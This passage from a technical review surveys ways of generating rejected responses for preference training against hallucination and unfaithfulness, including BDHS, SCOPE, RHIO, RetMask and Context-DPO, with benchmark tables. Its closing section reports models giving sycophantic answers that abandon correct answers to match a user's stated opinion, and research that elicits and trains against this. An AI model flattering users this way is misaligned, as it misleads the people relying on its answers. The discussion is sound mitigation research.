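Because POVID restores the correct text after every token, it cuts wrong phrases off halfway. For the Big Ben picture, Amirloo and colleagues got "Elizabeth Ben clock tower" and "a famous landraction" from POVID's procedure. Presumably the model was starting to write "Elizabeth Tower" and "landmark" when the procedure returned it to the correct text, "Big Ben" and "attraction". For the street sign, they got "H Street Street". Letting the model finish the sentence avoids these hybrids.

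The shared opening also focuses training on the words that follow it. Both responses begin with the same words after the same prompt, so any change in the log-probability of those words cancels in the DPO margin. In the example, training acts only from "a tall" onwards. BDHS computes the loss with the whole image visible to the model.

After the first wrong ending, the cancellation is no longer exact. The model wrote the telephone-box sentence to continue a text about Big Ben, but in the finished response that sentence follows one about a church. Such breaks are much milder than "landraction", but they could still show that a response was assembled from pieces.

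Very short answers need an extra step, because a model can often work out the rest of a sentence from an opening "Yes" or "No" without the picture. BDHS swaps the two words half of the time, so the resulting errors come partly from editing and not only from the model.

### Discarding rephrasings

Sometimes the model finishes the sentence correctly. For example, one question asks for the colour of a jetliner, which is blue and red. Without a mask, the model answered "red and blue". Using that as a rejected response would penalise a correct answer.

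BDHS therefore compares the two responses with a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is 1 when they point the same way. If the cosine is above 0.97, BDHS draws a new mask and new cutting points and tries again. After four failures, the masked model writes a fifth response without being given any of the correct answer, and BDHS accepts it regardless of similarity.

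More than 74% of responses differed enough from the correct answer to pass on the first try, and over 90% passed within four. With the picture fully blocked, about 7% still matched the correct answer on the fifth try. Either those answers are easy to guess or the model had memorized them, since LLaVA-1.6 was trained on these pictures and answers. With noise, over 99% of responses passed, but mainly because so many of them were complaints about blur.

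The noise result shows a weakness in the filter, which checks that a response is different but not that it is wrong. The threshold is also lenient, so a correct rewording, such as calling Big Ben the Elizabeth Tower, might well score below 0.97 and pass. But in a long description, a single wrong colour might change the vector so little that the filter discards a good negative.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes an approach that keeps doubtful pairs in the training data but gives them less weight. Each pair gets a weight of 1, 2 or 3, with near-rephrasings lowest and clear contradictions highest.

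### Noise and blocked attention compared

For the main test, Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 questions from POVID's dataset. They used the same chosen responses in every run, so differences between the trained models should come from the rejected responses. "Offline" means they generated the errors before training, and "online" means the model produced new errors as it trained.

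In MMHal-V, a judge model scores answers for hallucination and helpfulness. LLaVA-Bench measures the helpfulness of free-form answers. Object recall is the percentage of labelled objects that the model mentions in a detailed description. Higher is better in every column.

| Source of rejected responses | POPE | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
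| BDHS with noise, offline | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 41.38 | 75.16 |
| BDHS with blocked attention, offline | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
| BDHS with blocked attention, online | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 | 74.09 |
| Errors written by GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| GPT-4V errors plus POVID-style distortion | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 41.28 | 69.39 |

Blocking attention to the image worked better than adding noise, mostly on MMHal-V and MM-Vet. Milder noise still did worse: at five noise levels between 100 and 500 steps, MMHal-V scores stayed between 2.38 and 2.49, and MM-Vet scores never rose above 41.4. The mask threshold mattered much less, since thresholds of 0.98 and 0.99 and a complete block gave MMHal-V scores of 2.68, 2.71 and 2.80.

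Guidance from the correct answer mattered about as much as the choice between masking and noise. When the masked model wrote its responses without guidance, the MMHal-V score fell from 2.71 to 2.51, almost as low as with noise.

The gains over the untrained model are less impressive. Offline BDHS raised POPE by 2.4 points, LLaVA-Bench by 5.5 and object recall by 7.5, but left MMHal-V roughly unchanged; only the online version improved that score. The offline model describes more of what is in the picture, but the judge doesn't rate its answers as more truthful.

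Training on 5,000 human-corrected answers from RLHF-V had the opposite effect. MMHal-V rose to 3.35, but LLaVA-Bench fell to 72.1 and object recall to 64.7. A model can improve its MMHal-V score by saying less, as it can with CHAIR.

Amirloo and colleagues didn't include a run that fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses alone. POPE scores rose by about two points with every kind of rejected response in the table, so some of that gain may not come from BDHS.

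They also tried a second set of chosen responses, which LLaVA-1.5-7B had written and GPT-4V had ranked highly. With this set, offline BDHS gave an MMHal-V score of 2.87, compared with 3.01 for errors that GPT-4 wrote into the same answers. BDHS did better on POPE, MM-Vet and object recall. A stronger model's errors still seem better for reducing judged hallucinations, but BDHS gets fairly close without using a stronger model.

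### The re-test of POVID

The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding POVID's distortion to GPT-4V's errors. It raised the POPE score by 0.15 points but worsened every other result, including MMHal-V by 0.29. Zhou and colleagues had found that adding the distortion helped LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Amirloo and colleagues used a newer model, 5,000 pairs instead of POVID's 17,000, and the loss from POVID's public code. They also left out CHAIR, the measure on which the distortion had helped most, partly because they found that it missed many invented objects. Their result shows that the benefit doesn't carry over reliably to other models and tests, but it doesn't overturn the improvement on CHAIR.

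They suspect that the nonsensical phrases hurt performance. In side experiments with errors written by a language model, performance dropped when a reader could spot the errors without looking at the picture, which fits this explanation.

Nonsense can't fully explain these results, though. When they kept the noise and GPT-4V's errors but switched to sentence-by-sentence generation, LLaVA-Bench recovered to 84.4 and object recall to 75.1, but MMHal-V fell further, to 2.45. Replacing the noise with blocked attention gave an MMHal-V score of 2.72, so the noise itself seems to be what hurts MMHal-V.

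*BTS* (Shin, 2026) gives separate evidence that adding noise to a picture has a different effect from removing it. Without any training, Shin took LLaVA-1.5-7B's normal scores for each possible next token and subtracted the scores it gave with either a noisy picture or no picture, much as P2-DPO does to obtain its chosen responses. If noise only hid the picture, both subtractions should change the same answers. On 2,400 of POPE's hardest questions, subtracting the no-picture scores changed 54 answers, and subtracting the noisy-picture scores changed only 19 of those 54.

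Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.5% with the picture removed and fell to 80.7% with noise added. The comparison is unfair because Shin tuned only the no-picture version, but tuning is unlikely to explain all of the difference in which answers the two versions changed.

### How far the scores can be trusted

MMHal-V exists because Amirloo and colleagues got unexpected results from the original test, MMHal-Bench. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions and uses GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 wasn't given the images, so it compared each answer with a human-written one and a list of objects. It agreed with people 94% of the time on whether answers from two early models contained hallucinations.

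When Amirloo and colleagues compared two of their own models, they disagreed with the judge on 21 of the 96 questions. Asked how many people were in a picture, one model correctly said four and added that they were a man, a woman and two children. The judge marked this as a hallucination, apparently because the human answer gave only the number. In another case, a model invented a side view of a backpack and the judge missed it. MMHal-V keeps the questions and instructions but uses a newer judge, GPT-4o, and shows it the picture.

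Changing the judge matters a great deal for BDHS. Under the original judge, offline training with blocked attention lowered the score from 2.95 to 2.61, and the online version reached only 2.80. A judge without access to the image tends to give lower scores for extra detail, and BDHS-trained models mention more objects, so the new judge is probably fairer. But the researchers adopted it after seeing the old scores, and they don't report how often it agrees with people.

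With so few questions, the averages are also imprecise. Scores run from 0 to 6, and if individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, nearly as large as the online version's gain of 0.24. The advantage of blocked attention over noise is also small but more convincing, because it appeared at every noise level and again when training included GPT-4V's errors.

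Wording alone can change scores by a similar amount. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added hedging phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 MMHal-Bench answers without changing what the answers claimed. Three recent judge models gave the hedged answers average scores that were 0.17 to 0.20 higher. There is no evidence that BDHS makes a model hedge more, but a gain of 0.24 isn't large enough to rule out an effect of wording.

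POPE can be scored without a judge, but some of its labels are unreliable. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models' scores plateaued between 86 and 88. They checked 100 answers marked as mistakes and found that about 20 had incorrect or disputable labels. Some of these labels depended on whether a truck counts as a car.

They invited others to re-label the test, and *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) did so for all 500 pictures. Of the official "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With the corrected labels, one model fell from first to tenth place out of 17.

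This imbalance favours models that tend to say "yes", because they score points for confirming objects that aren't there. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) also found that yes-or-no tests partly measure a model's general tendency to agree or disagree. BDHS makes models mention more objects, and if it also makes them say "yes" more often, some of the gain on POPE could come from bad labels. Amirloo and colleagues don't give the share of "yes" answers, so this remains a guess. The difference of 0.15 between noise and blocked attention is about 14 answers in 9,000, which is too small to interpret.

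### Other ways of cutting off the picture

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier method much like BDHS, in which a model wrote the rejected captions without being given the picture. These captions differed so much from the correct ones that the model learned little from them, so the researchers had it continue from an opening sentence written with the picture in view.

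After training on 10,000 such pairs, an early 7-billion-parameter LLaVA invented objects in 13.5% of its captions, down from 17.5%. The chosen captions came from a decoding rule similar to P2-DPO's, and using that rule without training gave a rate of 13.8%. The negatives generated without the picture may therefore have added very little.

*Looking Back and Forth* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more recent variant and compares elicited negatives with ordinary ones, a comparison BDHS lacks. It uses questions about several pictures and blocks attention between the pictures, so the model can look at each one but can't compare them. On MUIRBench, a test of such questions, GLM-4.1V-9B scored 57.9 before training and 59.5 after DPO with its ordinary answers as the rejected responses. It scored 60.6, about one point higher, when the rejected responses came from the blocked model.

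Random blocking may not be the best choice either. *PEA-DPO* (2026) tests ways of damaging a picture for a loss that contrasts two pictures instead of two answers. Removing the most important content worked better than blacking out the whole picture or masking 30% of it at random. A mask that hid only the vectors for the clock tower might likewise produce more useful errors than a random one, but BDHS can't identify those vectors.

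Shin also trained on 2,347 pairs of very short answers, which LLaVA-1.5-7B had produced without the picture or any part of the correct answer to guide it. DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy on POPE by 1.6 points for random questions, 1.4 for questions about common objects, and 0.4 for the hardest questions, though the last drop could be chance. The trained model more often said objects were absent when they were present, and it didn't invent significantly fewer objects in captions.

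The rejected answers may be partly to blame. Shin removed those that matched or contained the correct answer, but not those that gave the correct answer in different words. For example, the rejected answer was "food" for a truck that sells ice cream, and "resting" for a cow lying down because it was tired. Training against answers like these penalizes the model for vague answers, or even for correct ones.

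Shin also measured how much the model's answers depended on the picture. Before training, the typical POPE answer was about twice as likely with the picture as without it. Afterwards, it was about 220,000 times as likely. Although the model relied on the picture far more after training, it got more of the questions wrong.

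## How are text models made to answer from memory instead of the supplied document?

Text models can also ignore evidence stated in the prompt. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two", probably because most of its training text was written before the 2022 win.

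An answer from memory can be true and still be unfaithful to the document. Duong and colleagues give the example of a patient record that lists pneumonia treated with "antibiotics". A model that writes "amoxicillin" may well be right, since doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but the record doesn't name a drug. Someone reading the summary can't tell that the model guessed.

Researchers can make a text model answer from memory simply by leaving out the document. They can then subtract the resulting predictions from the predictions it makes with the document as it writes, or turn them into rejected responses and train the model to avoid them.

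### Subtracting the remembered answer

Shi and colleagues' method, context-aware decoding, takes the first route and needs no training. The model scores every possible next token twice, with and without the document $c$, and draws the token from

$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}\big[(1+\lambda)\, s(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $s$ is the model's raw score and softmax turns scores into probabilities. P2-DPO uses the same rule with clean and noisy pictures. Here it can reverse the model's choice. If $\lambda$ is 1 and "Two" scores 5 with or without the document, it stays at 5, while a "Three" that scores 4 with the document and 1 without it rises to 7.

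The researchers tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with documents in which a random name replaces the true answer, so that memory and document disagree. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with normal decoding and 37.7% with the subtraction. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which Google had trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On unaltered documents, the subtraction lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%.

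The subtraction therefore helps most when a model largely ignores its documents. It also requires two sets of predictions for every token the model generates, whereas training adds no computation to each answer.

### Mixing in a model that can't see the document

SCOPE, Duong and colleagues' method, uses the no-document predictions to make rejected responses. They applied it to describing tables in words and to summarising articles, conversations and medical papers. They start with a pre-trained model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on half of the task's training data. For each example in the other half, this grounded model and the original pre-trained model write a rejected response together:

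$$y_t^- \sim (1-\alpha_t)\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}, c) + \alpha_t\, p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}), \qquad \alpha_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\alpha)$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the grounded model, which receives the document or table $c$, and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the pre-trained model, which receives only the words written so far. The switch $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, so each token comes entirely from one model or the other.

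One table in the data lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina. Suppose the text so far is "Daniel Henry Chamberlain was the". If the grounded model writes the next token, it will probably write "76th". If the pre-trained model does, it sees only those five words and might write "first". The grounded model could then add "governor of South Carolina", making a fluent but false sentence. Unlike POVID, SCOPE never restores the correct text after a token, so later words have to fit the mistake.

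The chosen response is the dataset's reference text. DPO then scores both responses with the document in the prompt. Because the pairs come from the second half of the data, the model hasn't been fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Fine-tuning on only half the data lowers faithfulness only slightly on ToTTo, the dataset that contains the governors table. Llama-2-7B scored 45.6 for faithfulness on the validation data after training on half of the examples and 46.0 after training on all of them.

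### How much memory to mix in

The value of $\alpha$ largely determines whether SCOPE works. At 0.1, the pre-trained model writes only about two tokens of a 20-token sentence, and about 12% of such sentences contain none of its tokens. Many of its tokens are also ones the grounded model would have picked, such as "of" after "governor". The rejected response is then often nearly as good as the chosen one, and it is hard for training to lower the probability of one without lowering the other's. Duong and colleagues saw both probabilities fall, an effect known as likelihood displacement, and the trained model began to repeat itself.

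At high values, the rejected response has little to do with the document. For the governors table, the sample at 0.8 was about a Japanese amateur astronomer. The model can distinguish such a response from the correct one almost immediately, so the pair soon contributes little to the DPO gradient. The trained model scored about the same as one with ordinary fine-tuning.

Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. In that range, the reference text kept its probability, the rejected text lost probability more gradually, and faithfulness improved. Duong and colleagues used validation data to choose the value for each model and dataset, settling on 0.4 for medical papers and usually 0.5 elsewhere.

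Even in this useful range, the errors aren't always realistic. At 0.4, one sample called Chamberlain the first woman elected governor in the United States, and at 0.6 another began with the word "Tags:", presumably a leftover from web pages in the pre-training data. A model fine-tuned on table descriptions would rarely make either error.

*TrueBrief* (2026) pairs each chosen summary with several rejected ones that contain increasing amounts of invented content, and averages the rejected summaries' terms in the DPO loss.

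### What SCOPE gained and what it cost

The table below compares SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, with and without context-aware decoding. All results are for Llama-2-7B. For table descriptions, a separate model estimates the probability that the table supports the description and the probability that the description covers each fact. The score is the lowest of these probabilities. For summaries, the score measures how well the source supports the summary. Higher scores are better.

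| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning plus context-aware decoding | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.42 | 46.33 | 51.88 |
| WebNLG (sets of linked facts) | 79.36 | 79.62 | 83.42 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 80.66 | 81.65 | 83.67 |
| XSum (BBC articles) | 56.25 | 57.58 | 65.10 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 46.89 | 52.68 | 58.17 |

Context-aware decoding achieved about half of SCOPE's gain on medical papers but no gain on ToTTo. The best subtraction strength the researchers found for ToTTo was 0.01, which practically switches the subtraction off. They suspect that the method suits general summarisation better than table description, where a model needs to adapt more to the task.

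Five annotators also compared 125 pairs of table descriptions. They judged SCOPE's more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 15.2%. The other 44.8% were ties, but the instructions counted two unfaithful descriptions as a tie, so the test doesn't show how often SCOPE's output was free of errors.

The main drawback was lower overlap with the reference summaries. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, fell from 34.92 to 27.58 on XSum, and from 36.25 to 24.61 with Mistral-7B. Overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness, as Duong and colleagues point out, but they also noticed that SCOPE's summaries tend to quote parts of the article directly. A copied sentence is almost certain to be faithful, even if it makes a poor summary, so some of the 8.85-point gain on XSum may come from copying. GPT-4 rated SCOPE's XSum summaries more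 faithful in 61.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 36.3%.

SCOPE helped less with a general-purpose model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions, Llama-2-7B scored 35.89 on ToTTo, and SCOPE raised this to 37.81.

A later paper, *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the pre-trained model is a poor source of errors for some tasks. It adapts SCOPE for search systems that ask the user a clarifying question, such as which aspect of a disease they want to know about. The question should concern something the retrieved passages cover. To generate errors, *RAC* replaces the pre-trained model with one fine-tuned to write clarifying questions without seeing the passages.

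On ClariQ, a dataset of clarifying questions, the model scored 51.32 for support from the passages before preference training. Training with SCOPE's original kind of negative lowered this slightly to 50.81, while the new kind raised it to 52.41. Kebir and colleagues found that text from the pre-trained model often didn't look like a clarifying question, which probably made the pairs too easy to tell apart. Their model without the passages at least writes in the required format, which may also be why they could set $\alpha$ at 0.7, above SCOPE's useful range.

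### Switching off the heads that copy from the document

SCOPE needs a second model to supply the guesses. Another approach leaves the document in the prompt but disables the parts of the model that copy from it. A language model's attention consists of many units called heads (Llama-2-7B has 1,024), each of which selects earlier tokens to draw on when the model writes the next one. Some, known as retrieval heads, are especially active when the model repeats something from its prompt.

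To find these heads, researchers insert a short answer, the "needle", into a long, unrelated text and ask the model for it. A head copies a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle as the model writes the same token. Its score on each test is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6. Its retrieval score is the average over many such tests.

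In their method RHIO, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025, *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*) switch off the 100 highest-scoring retrieval heads and have the model answer questions from documents. On CLAPNQ, a set of search questions with paragraph-length answers, this lowered the faithfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 80.14 to 35.85. Disabling 100 other heads chosen at random lowered it only to 77.12, so the drop comes mainly from losing those particular heads rather than from general damage to the model.

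The researchers also checked whether the induced errors resembled natural ones. They collected 50 unfaithful answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written normally and sorted them by hand into three types. "Fabricated" answers are entirely invented, "incomplete" ones are partly supported with the rest made up, and "inconsistent" ones contradict the documents. Incomplete answers were the most common type in both the natural and the induced sets, followed by fabricated ones.

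This evidence is useful because most work on elicited negatives includes no such comparison, but it's fairly weak. The sample is only fifty answers, and the error types are so broad that very different mistakes can fall into the same one. For example, an answer with an invented date and one with an invented cause of death would both count as incomplete if the rest of the answer was sound. Huang and colleagues don't report a similar breakdown for errors induced in other ways, so it's hard to know how close a match to expect by default.

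### Training on labelled errors

RHIO doesn't use DPO. It puts the label POS before faithful answers and NEG before unfaithful ones, and trains the model to write both:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid \text{POS}, x, c) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid \text{NEG}, x, c)$$

Here $y^+$ is the faithful answer and $y^-$ the unfaithful one. This loss does not directly lower the probability of an error. The model learns to produce errors after NEG and avoid them after POS, and users get the answers produced after POS. This avoids the probabilities of $y^+$ and $y^-$ falling together, but it relies on the model associating the labels with faithfulness and not with some other difference between the two sets of answers.

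RHIO also uses the labels when the model writes an answer. It applies the same subtraction rule as context-aware decoding, but subtracts the model's predictions after NEG instead of its predictions without the document. Huang and colleagues measured how each step affected average faithfulness on GroundBench, which combines five question-answering datasets whose documents contain enough information to answer the questions.

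| Training and decoding | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on faithful answers only | 72.98 | 74.40 |
| Adding labelled unfaithful answers | 80.03 | 80.42 |
| Also subtracting the NEG predictions | 82.35 | 83.77 |

Training on the errors accounts for about three-quarters of the 7B model's gain over fine-tuning. The subtraction adds 2.32 points, but replacing it with context-aware decoding gave only slightly worse results, so most of those points could probably have been gained without the NEG label.

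Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from leaving things out. On one of the five datasets, the 7B model covered 42.07% of the reference answer's claims, down from 47.85%. But human raters, who assessed the 13B model, gave RHIO's answers 3.8 out of 5 for completeness and the fine-tuned model's 3.2, so the automatic measure may understate how complete RHIO's answers are.

The results are harder to interpret because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a newer and much larger model, wrote the faithful answers, while the disabled Llama-2 models wrote the unfaithful ones. POS and NEG therefore differ in writing style as well as in whether their claims are true. Imitating the larger model is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 75.87 on GroundBench, below the 80.03 that Llama-2-7B reached through training.

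The same issue affects RHIO's comparison with other ways of making errors. Swapping names or relations in the faithful answers helped only marginally, and prompting Llama-2 to write an unfaithful answer helped less than disabling its retrieval heads. A larger model made the swaps in answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the altered answers kept the style of the faithful ones. The labels were therefore less tied to style, which could partly explain the smaller gain. Prompting is the fairer comparison because Llama-2 wrote the errors in both cases. According to Huang and colleagues, the prompted answers mostly contained outright fabrications, so they covered fewer kinds of mistake.

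The 7B and 13B models each improved more when trained with their own errors than with the other's. This supports the idea that a model learns best from its own mistakes, but the two models are closely related, and errors from an unrelated model would make a stronger test.

As with SCOPE's $\alpha$, the amount of damage matters. Disabling 100 heads gave better training data than disabling 50, but 150 was too many, probably because the answers became less coherent.

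### Do the errors have to come from retrieval heads?

RHIO's control with randomly chosen heads shows that retrieval heads matter for faithful answers, but it doesn't show that they matter for training, because the researchers didn't train a model on errors from the other heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026) did that training in *From Interpretability to Performance*. Their method, RetMask, uses DPO with the model's normal answer as the chosen response and the answer it gives without its retrieval heads as the rejected one. Unlike in RHIO, the same model writes both responses.

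They tested the trained models on HELMET, which measures how well a model handles long inputs in tasks such as summarising, answering questions and citing sources. It isn't purely a test of faithfulness. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as follows after training with different rejected responses:

| Source of rejected responses | HELMET score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 46.40 |
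| Retrieval heads disabled | 48.68 |
| Other heads disabled | 47.19 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 |
| The model's own worse answers, picked by a judge | 46.05 |

Disabling retrieval heads worked best, but disabling other heads produced about a third of the gain, and using a smaller model to write the rejected answers produced half. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the smaller model's answers worked as well as those from the model with disabled retrieval heads. Some of the benefit apparently comes from training against a weaker answer, regardless of why it is weaker.

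Results on Qwen3-8B were less clear. At 128,000 tokens, RetMask raised the model's score from 44.73 to 45.62, but disabling random heads raised it to 45.86. At 8,000 tokens, disabling random heads lowered the score from 53.20 to 49.99, while RetMask raised it slightly. Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works better when a few heads do most of the copying, and in Qwen3 the copying is spread across more heads.

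Ma and Okazaki trained on ordinary chat prompts averaging about 64 tokens, with hardly any long documents, yet the model improved at finding information in inputs thousands of times longer. The method needed many of these prompts, though. Cutting the dataset from 294,000 examples to about 10,000 reduced Llama-3.1's gain at 128,000 tokens from 2.28 points to 0.49.

Vision-language models have similar heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies the heads that attend to the right object when Qwen2.5-VL-7B has to draw a bounding box around it. With 20 of these heads disabled, the model still wrote valid coordinates but placed the box correctly only about 7% of the time, compared with 86% when 20 random heads were disabled. Its accuracy on counting questions fell from 83.9% to 61.5%, which suggests a way to provoke miscounts, an error that masking objects doesn't obviously produce.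 The paper also uses these heads to make DPO pairs and reports that this improved how well the model locates objects.

### Writing the remembered answer by hand

A researcher who already knows what a model remembers does not need to elicit the remembered answer from it. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts with well-known facts from Wikidata, a public database, and has GPT-4 write a short passage about each. Software then replaces the key names so that each passage contradicts the facts.

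In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen in the passage, and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is president of the United States. The question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen. The chosen response uses the passage to reach the answer Komšić, and the rejected response uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

Bi and colleagues build both responses from templates without sampling the model, so the rejected response isn't strictly an elicited negative. They choose facts about popular subjects, which the model probably knows. The templates have a clear advantage over SCOPE and RHIO because the model can't use clumsy wording to tell apart two responses with the same style and structure. But they cover only errors in which a remembered fact replaces a conflicting one in the document, so they don't train the model to avoid additions such as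 "amoxicillin".

The next table gives the percentage of answers that followed the altered passage, for questions that required only one fact. The prompting method presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to answer from it.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on chosen responses | Prompting | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
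| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 58.0 | 74.3 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone barely changed the scores, while adding the rejected ones roughly doubled or tripled the scores of three of the four models. This may be the best evidence so far that rejected responses matter, but the fine-tuned models scored so close to the untrained ones that the fine-tuning may have been too light for a fair comparison. Pan and colleagues found almost no such difference in general conversation. The rejected response should matter more here, because it contains exactly the answer the model is inclined to give.

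Context-DPO's advantage over prompting was also much smaller on harder questions. When Llama-2-7B had to combine several altered facts, it scored 52.7% with Context-DPO and 50.7% with prompting.

Bi and colleagues built their training and test questions the same way, which favours their method. They also tested it on altered documents from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where it raised the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that followed the document from 50.8% to 88.9%. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it much on documents that don't contradict what the model knows.

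Whether a model should follow these passages is debatable. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, followed them only 12.1% of the time on single-fact questions, which Bi and colleagues count as a failure. It is a failure if the user wants to know what the document says, but ignoring the document is better if the user wants to know who is president. In every Context-DPO pair, the chosen answer is false in the real world and the rejected one is true, so the training could teach a model to repeat whatever a document claims.

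Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check for damage to the model's knowledge. Accuracy on its main multiple-choice measure changed little. The largest drop was from 54.69% to 52.67%, for Mistral-7B. But these questions come without a document, so they don't test what the model does with a misleading one.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) builds DPO pairs for the same question with misleading, correct, irrelevant and no accompanying text. A model can't match the preferred answers in all four cases by always following the text or always ignoring it. The method is called SCOPE, but it is separate from Duong and colleagues' method of the same name.

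## How are sycophantic answers elicited, and do they help as negatives?

A model answering from a supplied document should usually put the document ahead of its memory. But when a user offers an opinion, the model can often answer correctly from memory, and its error is to abandon that answer. Researchers elicit this error either by adding a realistic user cue, such as "I like answer A", or by explicitly telling the model to be sycophantic.

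During training, researchers keep the cue in the prompt but remove the instruction to flatter, so the loss penalises the flattering answer as a reply to a normal question. Because the model was partly following that instruction when it produced the answer, its flattery may be more exaggerated than any an ordinary user gets.

### Training with and without the rejected answer

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared methods that use the same questions but differ in whether they use the negative. Their DPO version favours the answer to the clean prompt (without the user's opinion) over the answer to the cued one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) drops the rejected response and fine-tunes the model to give its clean answer to the cued prompt. The loss, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets it out, is for a single cued prompt

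$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid p_{\text{cued}})$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) doesn't use answers at all. It compares the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token of the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{cued}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

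Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$ in the model being trained, and $\theta_0$ is the frozen model before training. The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share. If the user says "I like answer A" and then asks the question, ACT trains the model to process the question as if the opinion were not there.

Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested whether it could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on cued prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. This raised the share of answers that resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%.

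For training, they took questions from three public collections and had the user prefer a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, again with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not follow the suggestion, with the models ordered by their percentage before training. Each figure comes from the best of several learning rates.

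| Model | Before training | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

DPO was the best method on the smallest model and the worst on the other four. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it nearly doubled the rate at which the model gave in, from 14% to 27%. The model's accuracy on plain MMLU questions barely moved, from 90.3% to 89.6%, so it had not become less knowledgeable. A fourth method, fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5, cut that accuracy to 66.4%.

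DPO and BCT train towards the same clean answers, but the negatives may not be the only reason their results differ. BCT directly makes the clean answer more likely, while DPO only widens the gap between the clean answer and the negative and can let both become less likely, as happened with SCOPE's weakest negatives.

Irpan and colleagues don't explain the drop on Gemini, but a likely cause is that many of the negatives weren't errors. A model that resists 86% of suggestions will usually give the same correct answer with and without the cue. The "rejected" response is then a correct answer in slightly different words, and DPO makes it less likely on prompts where the model should give it. The table fits this explanation. Models that gave in less often before training had fewer real errors among their negatives, and DPO's effect falls almost steadily across them, from a gain of 23 points on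 Gemma 2 2B to a loss of 13 on Gemini. BCT's gain also shrinks, because there is less to fix, but it never becomes a loss.

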